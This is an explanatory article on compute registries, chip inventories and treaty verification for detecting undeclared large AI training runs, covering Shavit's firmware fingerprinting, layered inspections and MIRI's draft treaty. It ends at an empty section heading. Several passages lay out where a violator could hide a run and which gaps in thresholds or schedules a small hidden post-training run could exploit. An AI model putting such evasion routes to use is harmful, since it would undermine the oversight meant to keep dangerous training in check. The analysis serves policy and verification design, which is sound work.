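# Compute Registries and the Detection of Undeclared Large AI Training Runs

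## What an undeclared training run is and where it could be hidden

A compute registry is an official record of the computing power that organizations use to build artificial intelligence. It can be a run registry, which lists training runs with their size, location, purpose and operator, or a chip inventory, which lists specialized chips, their holders and their locations. Both start from self-reports, so their value depends on whether an authority could find someone who reported nothing. An undeclared run is a training run that its operator should have reported to an authority but did not, wherever it takes place.

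### Training, compute and agency

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly until its outputs score well on some objective. This process consists of arithmetic operations on chips. Each operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is the run's size, or training compute.

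The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that perform a huge number of simple operations at once. Analysts usually add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contrasts them with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, and notes that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The brief also warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

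Training usually has two parts. In pre-training, the first and largest, the model learns to predict data, such as the next fragment of a text. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. Which computation counts toward a training run's total is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out one convention for the EU's AI Act, include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that the developer discards. They exclude safety evaluations, exploratory experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a system's output during post-training. An inspector who adds up chip-hours will therefore count work that the official total omits.

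Agentic training makes a model pursue goals by taking actions. Developers typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions, is rewarded for some outcomes and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Non-agentic training teaches a model only to predict or explain. A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves in order to win, while a model that has only learned the statistics of human text has no such goal.

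### The exemption and the problem it creates

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) draw that last contrast in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they argue for steering AI development away from agents. They trace the danger of losing control over AI to systems that combine three properties: intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions the system can take. They claim that removing any one of these would remove most of the danger. Their proposed alternative, the Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but has no lasting goals and can only output probabilities. One component generates theories that explain the observed data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Bengio still presented this as the safer path in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the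 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

Bengio and colleagues argue that only global coordination can end the race toward powerful agents, and that countries may find it easier to coordinate if they can get many of AI's benefits by a safer route. They don't draft a law, but the obvious way to write one would be to exempt declared non-agentic training from the limits on agentic training. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes a similar distinction, but between general and narrow AI. It would stop the creation of more capable general AI, permit narrow AI, and send inspectors to check that the medium-scale training it allows uses only approved methods.

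An inspector who finds 30,000 chips being used for training has found a violation if all large runs are banned. But if the ban has an exemption for Scientist AI, the run may be legal, and the inspector has to establish what kind of training it is, which the number of chips doesn't show.

The two kinds of training also overlap. Bengio and colleagues describe today's language models as starting out without goals and acquiring them later, through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. An exempt pre-training run could therefore supply most of what an agent needs, and the offense might be a smaller run added at the end. The stages are also becoming harder to separate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that developers who do large-scale post-training on an existing model can skip the architectural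 design and may need fewer preparatory experiments, which shortens the time from decision to finished model. They also expect some developers to move to continuous training, which has no clear start or end to declare.

Agency also comes in degrees, so an operator and an inspector could disagree in good faith about how to classify a run.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use outside software to turn a finished Scientist AI into an agent. The software would repeatedly prompt the model for the next step toward a goal and act on the answers. No training takes place, so a registry of training runs would not detect this misuse. Bengio and colleagues want further safeguards and legal measures against it, which the search for undeclared runs cannot replace.

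### Rented chips, undeclared sites and misreported work

Anyone who trains an agent in secret needs chips. These could be rented from a cloud provider, housed at an undeclared site, or housed at a declared site whose operator misreports how they are used. The authority lacks different information in each case.

With rented cloud chips, the authority may know the building and its owner, typically a large provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but it does not know who the customer is or what they are doing. The provider knows more because it collects data on workloads for billing and performance monitoring.

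The authority does not know that an undeclared site contains chips. Watching the famous AI companies would not solve this problem. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The remainder is large, though most of it is presumably in ordinary commercial use.

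At a declared site, the authority knows the location, the owner and perhaps every chip, but lacks a true account of what the chips did. The operator might fail to report a run or understate its size, which Erben and colleagues treat as separate forms of non-compliance. An exemption for non-agentic training also gives the operator a reason to describe agentic training as non-agentic, even if it reports the run and its size correctly.

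*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem differently, by what the verifier already knows. The first task is to make sure that the use of known AI data centers is accounted for. The second is to make sure that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations. Rented chips and unreported work at declared sites belong to the first task, and undeclared sites to the second. Baker and colleagues treat a run that the operator declares under a false description separately, as a problem with the accuracy of declarations. The exemption makes that accuracy much more important than it would be under a plain size limit.

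Their framework implies that the whole system is about as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator chooses the hiding place with the lowest chance of discovery. Excellent chip records do little if nobody checks cloud customers. Small violations in several places can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for example by checking each part against half the overall limit.

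### How many chips a run needs

The size of a run follows from four quantities:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilization × time (seconds)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The European Commission gives the same formula to developers who must estimate their own training compute.

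NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100's peak speed as 2,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without it, the peak is half as high, or about 10^15 FLOP per second. (The Commission uses 989 trillion.) The table below assumes 40% utilization and a 100-day run, which is within the two to six months that Erben and colleagues call typical for a full run. NVIDIA (2022) gives a maximum power of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Assuming cooling adds another tenth, the total is 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

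With these inputs, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The last column compares each run with the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of the largest AI data centers, which Epoch AI puts at 700,000 H100-equivalents.

| Run size | H100 chips for 100 days | Power with server and cooling | Share of a 700,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | 41 MW | 4% |
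| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.4% |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.04% |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 29 | 41 kW | 0.004% |

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, that would require about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts. The 10^25 row marks the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The bottom row, 10^23 FLOP, is roughly what developers use to train models with one or a few billion parameters. The Commission checks this figure by approximating a language model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on). By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A run in the bottom row fits into four servers.

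These figures are rounded and depend on several assumptions. At the 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in its examples, the top row falls to about 23,000 chips. The length of the run matters more. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4,800 chips to finish in two months, but only about 1,100, drawing 1.5 megawatts, to finish in nine. Epoch AI estimates that runs much longer than nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. A violator might not care about the economics, but a longer run also gives inspectors and informants more time to notice it. The H100's listed speed doubles for 8-bit numbers, so an inspector who wrongly assumes 16-bit arithmetic could underestimate the work by a factor of two. Newer chips each do more work, so a real site may hold fewer of them than the table suggests.

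The last column shows why the hiding places call for different methods. At an undeclared site, the size of the run is itself a clue, since someone had to acquire 29,000 chips and 41 megawatts to power them. Inside a very large declared site, the same run is a few percent of normal activity, and a run of 10^25 FLOP is a negligible share. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the largest data center at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs in a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

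### The legal threshold and the detection threshold

The legal threshold is the amount of training compute above which an operator must declare a run, or above which the law forbids it. Legislators set it and can amend it. The detection threshold is the smallest hidden run that a monitoring system would probably catch in time to act. It depends on records, sensors, inspectors and informants, so no one can set it by decree, and it will differ between hiding places.

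To detect a run "in time", a method must find it before training ends. Erben and colleagues judge that a notification at the end of training comes too late to prevent anything, and the same holds for discovery. A method that takes a year would therefore detect a 100-day run too late, even if its answer were correct.

Some illegal runs could escape verification if the legal threshold is lower than the detection threshold. Suppose a law forbids undeclared agentic runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 290 chips in the table. Baker and colleagues limit their verification methods to runs that use thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, or roughly 10^25 FLOP and up, so runs between the two thresholds would be illegal and quite possibly undetected. They argue that going lower could mean intruding on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware, and that methods relying on sampling and approximation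 may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. A lower threshold also covers many more models. Epoch AI cautions that at thresholds around 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, even without counting hidden ones.

Rising algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, will push the runs that matter further down the table. The exemption has a similar effect because of how the law counts compute. Under the Commission's method, a developer who builds on an existing model must include the compute that went into it. If a declared, exempt pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP is followed by hidden agentic post-training of 10^24 FLOP, the finished model legally counts as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the hidden part that a monitoring system has to find uses only about 290 chips.

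## The case for registries of training runs, chips and data centers

Supporters of registries would require the owner of every AI chip to explain what that chip did, and would treat a missing or false explanation as a violation in itself. They do not expect inspectors to find 290 chips by looking for them. Developers who declare their runs and keep proper records could continue training.

### An explanation for every chip

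*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this idea into a technical design, using the 2022 language model Chinchilla as one of its reference points. Shavit argues that useful and criminal models need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so a government that cannot tell them apart may suppress both. The design assumes that a violator, whether a company or a state, will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Such a violator will let inspectors in, because refusing would look like guilt.

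In this design, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, would interrupt the chip at random moments to copy the model parameters in its memory. Developers split a large model across many chips, so each copy would hold only a fragment of the model. The firmware would then compute a hash of the fragment, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The chip's owner would keep the fragment, and the inspector would later read the hash.

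A fingerprint means little on its own, so the developer has to keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce a transcript that would have led to exactly that fragment. Training is nearly deterministic and a fragment contains millions of numbers or more, so Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could invent a false transcript that leads to the same fragment. Inspectors cannot repeat the whole run, since that would take as much computation as the original. They would have to check parts of it without seeing the developer's secrets.

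The last part of the design covers the supply chain. Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so the countries that make advanced chips would track each one from the factory to its owner. Shavit considers this feasible because few companies make these chips.

The transcript is the most valuable record for deciding on an exemption. Shavit notes that an inspector could use it to learn, among other things, what fraction of training steps use reinforcement learning, and gives the example of a rule that caps a model's benchmark performance once its reinforcement learning for writing code exceeds a set number of FLOP. A rule that exempts a Scientist AI but restricts agents needs the same kind of information, which counts of chips or FLOP cannot supply.

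Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. If a randomly chosen chip has a probability q of holding evidence of the illegal run, the number of inspections needed to find at least one such chip with probability p is

inspections = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spends a year on a run of about 10^25 FLOP. At 100% utilization, the best case for the violator, the run occupies 314 chips. If each chip saves a fragment every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one after a month. Then q, the share of the company's chips that hold a fragment, is about 0.3%, and Shavit calculates that 771 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of catching the run. For the same chance, a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would take 60 inspections. A run the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take about 24,000, or nearly a quarter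 of the company's chips.

Shavit also estimated the number of inspections needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can do 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021 to check nuclear sites. This is probably the most encouraging number in the literature on detection, but by the same formula, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors. The number of inspectors also rises in proportion to the world's total computing power.

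The guarantee also covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a fragment from the first half could belong to a legal run that was about to stop. To catch a violator before it exceeds the threshold, inspectors would have to set their detection target at a fraction of the threshold and sample continuously, which again means more inspections.

Shavit leaves several problems open. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and the firmware has no simple way to recognize training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that an owner agrees to have monitored. A violator would prefer to use the others. Manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the security features that the design requires. These unmonitored chips limit how small a training run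 an authority can detect, however many inspectors it hires.

### Six layers instead of one

A system that depends entirely on firmware fails if someone defeats the firmware. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. They based the scheme on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts.

One layer is security features inside the chips, as in Shavit's design. Two others use devices that inspectors attach from outside. Network taps copy the data that chips send to one another, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors use these measurements to estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared uses add up to that total, much as nuclear inspectors account for material. The remaining three layers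 rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence services.

The main argument for combining the layers is that they have different weaknesses. Built-in features reveal the most about what a chip did, but inspectors must trust whoever made the chip, and owners may have to replace insecure chips. Engineers could fit taps and sensors to existing chips, though the strongest taps need redesigned hardware and the sensors need separate trusted computers to analyze their data. A whistleblower program needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

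If each layer had a 50% chance of exposing a given violation, and the layers failed independently, one violation in 64 would escape all six. In practice, the layers are not fully independent. If only a handful of committed people know about a run, whistleblowing, interviews and probably intelligence are all less likely to expose it, and a small post-training run needs fewer people than a large project. Inspectors also get no information from taps and sensors about a building where nobody has installed them. These devices help against undeclared sites only indirectly, because if they leave little room for secret work on known chips, a violator has to obtain unknown ones.

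Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, including the various ways someone might circumvent the system. But they expect violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. For now, that leaves the three layers that rely on people, plus weaker supplements such as satellite images.

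Some of the research is under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware firm's pilot system, which uses network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips to recompute declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports promising tests of an electrical sensor. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop organized by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Yet Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described the builders of these tools in August as a small group of engineers. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges in a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty signed today would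 probably mean switching data centers off, and the tools would later allow governments to turn them back on.

### From methods to an agreement

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), an Oxford report, also finds workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, though not on every subject. Detailed rules on mobile devices, such as AI-enabled weapons, would face severe political obstacles. A large training run is a better candidate for verification because it uses thousands of chips in a fixed place for months. Harack argues that research and policy changes made now, before any agreement, would make later inspections cheaper and less threatening to national security.

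Countries would also need a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes access to advanced chips as the incentive. An international agency would certify each country's rules for large training runs, and uncertified countries could not import advanced chips. A similar condition for registries would give importing countries a strong motive to keep honest records, but it would have less influence on a country that makes its own chips.

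The most ambitious of these proposals is *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". It is a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and put off superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, the two governments enforce the agreement by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and moving nearly all of them to licensed data centers that each side may audit.

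According to the same essay, the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% amounts to 15,000 H100-equivalents for every million that a country owns, enough for a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP every 100 days under the assumptions in the earlier table. Plan A tolerates this. It assumes that the other side hides as many chips as it can and uses them for dangerous military AI, and it calculates that such a project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Verification then succeeds if the number of hidden chips stays too small to matter for long enough, even if inspectors never find the run itself. This goal is much less demanding, and more plausible, than catching every illegal run of 10^24 FLOP.

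In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) writes that members of the team behind this calculation had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an AI-driven burst of progress about sixfold, with an 80% confidence range of 3.5 to 8. Larsen calls this relationship central to estimating how well any control on compute would work.

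Plan A also could not allow a Scientist AI exemption until training verification worked. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that the plan would start by verifying inference, the running of finished models, and would add verified training later. Inspectors would first establish that monitored chips are doing no training of any kind. In the story this stage is short, and AI scaling resumes in January 2030. Only training verification lets some training continue, and Lui regards it as arguably the harder technical problem.

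### What a run registry would record

Several proposals contain parts of a run registry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closest to a complete design. It proposes that AI companies log all the computing they do. Each entry would record the chip-hours a job used, along with details such as the type of chip, the type of work, the user, the model and the data. The log is meant to show how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable, but an authority could also use it to look for undeclared training.

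A registry needs separate filings from the developer and the data center operator. The developer knows what a run is for and how the training works, while the operator knows which chips the run used and for how long. Any disagreement between the two filings gives an inspector a lead. Belfield suggests both approval before a run starts and usage reports from data centers. When one company is both developer and operator, as the largest AI companies often are, this cross-check is lost and inspectors need physical evidence instead.

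Combining these ideas with Shavit's transcripts gives a registry along the following lines.

| Entry | Who files | When | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, training method, expected FLOP, starting model | Developer | Before training | Review of the plan, later the transcript |
| Site and serial numbers of the chips | Data center operator | Before training and after each change | Chip inventory, visits to the site |
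| Chip-hours by job, user and model | Operator or cloud provider | At regular intervals | Developer's filing, taps and sensors |
| Fingerprints of the training transcript | Developer | During training | Fragments saved by randomly chosen chips |
| Final FLOP and fingerprint of the finished model | Developer | At the end | Sum of the earlier entries |

The entry for the starting model lets the authority see which later runs build on a declared, exempt model. Regular filings would also cover continuous training.

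An inspector could use the registries to check a declared training run against the chips in a data center. If a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days, the earlier assumptions imply about 2,900 H100s and 7 million chip-hours, and the operator's log should show roughly that much work under the run's name. The inspector draws serial numbers at random from the chip inventory, finds those chips and reads their fingerprints. A chip assigned to the run should hold fragments that match the run's transcript, and a chip reported as serving customers that month should hold parameters from a finished, declared model. The operator would need to explain any other contents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if inspectors get access to the data centers. Reading fingerprints would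 have to wait for the new firmware.

Logs without physical checks are much weaker. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat, and estimate that robust auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. That would be enough to tell whether a company has shifted a large part of its compute from research to serving customers. But at a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, a 6% error is 42,000 H100-equivalents, and a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 29,000, so it could fit within the error.

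The list of declared runs would be short enough for a modest-sized office to read every filing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the labor would go into the chip inventory and the inspections.

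### What the law has required so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was probably the closest any government has come to such a registry. It required companies to report planned and ongoing training above 10^26 FLOP, and owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the training threshold was only 10^23 FLOP, a precedent for rules that depend on the kind of training as well as its size. Clusters had to be reported only above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, so a site with 29,000 of these chips could have completed a reportable run in 100 days without itself being reportable. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The same 10^26 figure appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule that the government has also abandoned.

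The EU's AI Act sets a notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The second condition can lead a company to file before training ends, while there is still time to act. But a notification duty alone does not expose unreported or understated runs, because it relies on the company breaking the rule to report itself.

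California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework. The law also requires reports of serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, a version of the whistleblower layer. It does not require a filing for each training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China require developers to report on what their systems can do. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 creates an inventory of chips that officials could use to check whether a company had left out a run.

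## The case for banning large runs and gathering all chips into monitored sites

The registries described so far leave large training runs legal and are meant to detect undeclared ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban large training runs. It would also move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored buildings and require owners to switch off any of those chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

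The ban and the monitored sites are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome of building it with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. In their design, the United States and China lead a coalition of countries, and each has a veto on its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers and coordinates monitoring. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in the text as best guesses that need more study.

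### Why declarations would not be enough

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute, which an authority can measure in advance. They want the limit set well below the point where models become dangerous, because once a dangerous model exists, an authority would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the treaty came out, describes this as much harder, because inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is using such a model to do AI research. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter yet, but that assumption becomes weaker the longer governments wait.

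Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone. Some owners would refuse to take part, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough either. New chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power, but the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

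Scher and colleagues also don't think governments can rely on the chips to report on themselves, as in Shavit's design, because owners could decline to install new firmware. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that would hold up against capable states that fear getting caught. Until then, inspectors need physical access to the chips, so they must know where the chips are.

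Distrust is also a problem for the draft treaty, because each government would collect the chips in its own territory. Scher concedes that both powers might set some aside for secret projects, and that other countries would find this hard to rule out.

### Three limits on training

The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit would have banned the training of models that already existed. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of that time. They also want a buffer against better algorithms, though it shrinks as algorithms improve.

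The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, mainly because of models that developers trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but they could stop large modifications. The definitions therefore count any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, however the developer describes it.

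Scher and colleagues would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. They chose this level because models of that size have so far appeared harmless and because hobbyists would not reach it by accident. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach it, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. With the 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization assumed earlier, it would take about 18 days.

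Before training starts, the developer must provide much more than a registry entry: supervised access for the Technical Body's staff to all the code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the Technical Body can request copies of the model and pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated 30 days of silence from the authority as approval unless it asked for more time. The newer procedure is safer for detection but probably much slower for developers.

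The Technical Body may revise all three limits, subject to the council's veto. Its head can also change them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a comparable proposal, would also let an international agency lower a compute limit to compensate for better algorithms.

### Finding and gathering the chips

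Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly to fit the training limits, because 16 H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. They also wanted to spare individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A higher threshold is also easier to enforce, because larger clusters are easier to find. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and 10,000 probably easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they say the threshold might have to fall to eight, the number Scher gave in the talk.

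Gathered chips could remain privately owned. Large data centers could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The facilities must be few enough to monitor and quick to reach; the draft suggests within 12 hours of an international airport. Scher and colleagues add that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

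Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its clusters, and the connections between them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which included inventories of warships, and the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. They do not explain why they chose 120 and 90 days, but an appendix sets out how quickly authorities should find clusters of each size. The table below combines this schedule with the time each cluster needs to reach the training limits. The values in the 10^23 FLOP column are one-tenth of those in the 10^24 column.

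| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^22 FLOP | Days to 10^23 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 73 | 731 | Year 2 |

The schedule is better designed than it first appears, because at each size in the table, authorities would find the cluster in roughly the time it needs to complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP. The schedule is weaker for sizes between the last two rows. A cluster of 50 chips would need about eight months for such a run, but authorities might take two years to find it. Until then, it would be in the register only if its owner declared it.

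The post-training limit fits the schedule much less well. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in 12 days, long before day 100. A cluster of exactly 16 chips, which nobody has to register, could reach it in 73 days. This gap matters for an exemption, because developers usually add agency in post-training. The 16-chip line leaves banned post-training practical on unregistered chips, though it makes a banned run from scratch impractical.

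Other rules would keep the register accurate after the first count. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within a country, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move, and the notice gives them time to get there, though Scher and colleagues don't say why they chose 14 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, because someone might otherwise report it as scrap, repair it and use it elsewhere. Monitoring begins at the factory, so that new chips enter the register before anyone can divert them. These rules don't account for chips that smugglers moved before the treaty.

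### Challenge inspections

A country that suspects an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection, an idea Scher and colleagues take from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face at most 20 inspections of this kind a year, unless the council agrees on another number. Scher and colleagues don't explain either figure, but a short deadline leaves less time to remove evidence, and a cap presumably protects countries from harassment.

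The cap of twenty applies to challenge inspections, which follow up specific leads from informants, satellites or sales records. Shavit's much larger figure of 771 inspections a year for a single large company was for random checks of known chips. Servers and cooling equipment are easy to recognize from inside a building, so one visit can settle whether it is a data center. The cap would matter more in a search for clusters of a few dozen chips, because many leads could be false.

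The approval rule seems a more serious weakness. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier version left this decision to a majority of a 15-member council. In the newer text, the two countries rely more on their own intelligence services, and the Technical Body must give them everything it learns. A country that blocked an inspection would also attract suspicion, and the treaty permits responses ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.

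### What an exemption would look like

The draft treaty has no exemption for non-agentic AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not the system has goals of its own. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so an operator could not defend an undeclared run by claiming to be training a harmless Scientist AI.

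The Technical Body may grant exceptions in advance for activities its head considers safe, including runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The draft gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. A Scientist AI could qualify under the wording, but it would be unlike those examples because Bengio and colleagues want it to reason about the world in general. Its supporters would have to convince the head of the Technical Body, and either the United States or China could still veto the decision. The earlier version required a two-thirds vote of the council instead.

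For detection, exempting named runs is better than exempting a whole category, because inspectors would know each exempt run and its location and could read the code before training began. But an exemption for a large Scientist AI would leave a capable model that someone could later turn into an agent. The post-training limit would outlaw the earlier example of hidden agentic training, which used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. But post-training below 10^22 FLOP would not have to be reported, so the authority would also have to control who could copy the finished model.

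The draft treaty also has a whitelist of permitted techniques. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on this list, and inspectors check the code against it. Scher and colleagues intend the whitelist to catch new algorithms, whose appearance would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training agents, is an established method and would presumably be on the list. The new methods that a Scientist AI needs would not be on it until the Technical Body added them. As drafted, the whitelist could therefore make it easier to train an agent than a Scientist AI.

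The research rules create a similar obstacle. They permit work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling, but restrict new methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable. Article VIII of the earlier version also restricted research into any AI paradigm beyond machine learning. Under the newer text, the Technical Body could either prohibit work on a Scientist AI or allow it as "controlled" research, which the body would monitor.

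### What it would cost

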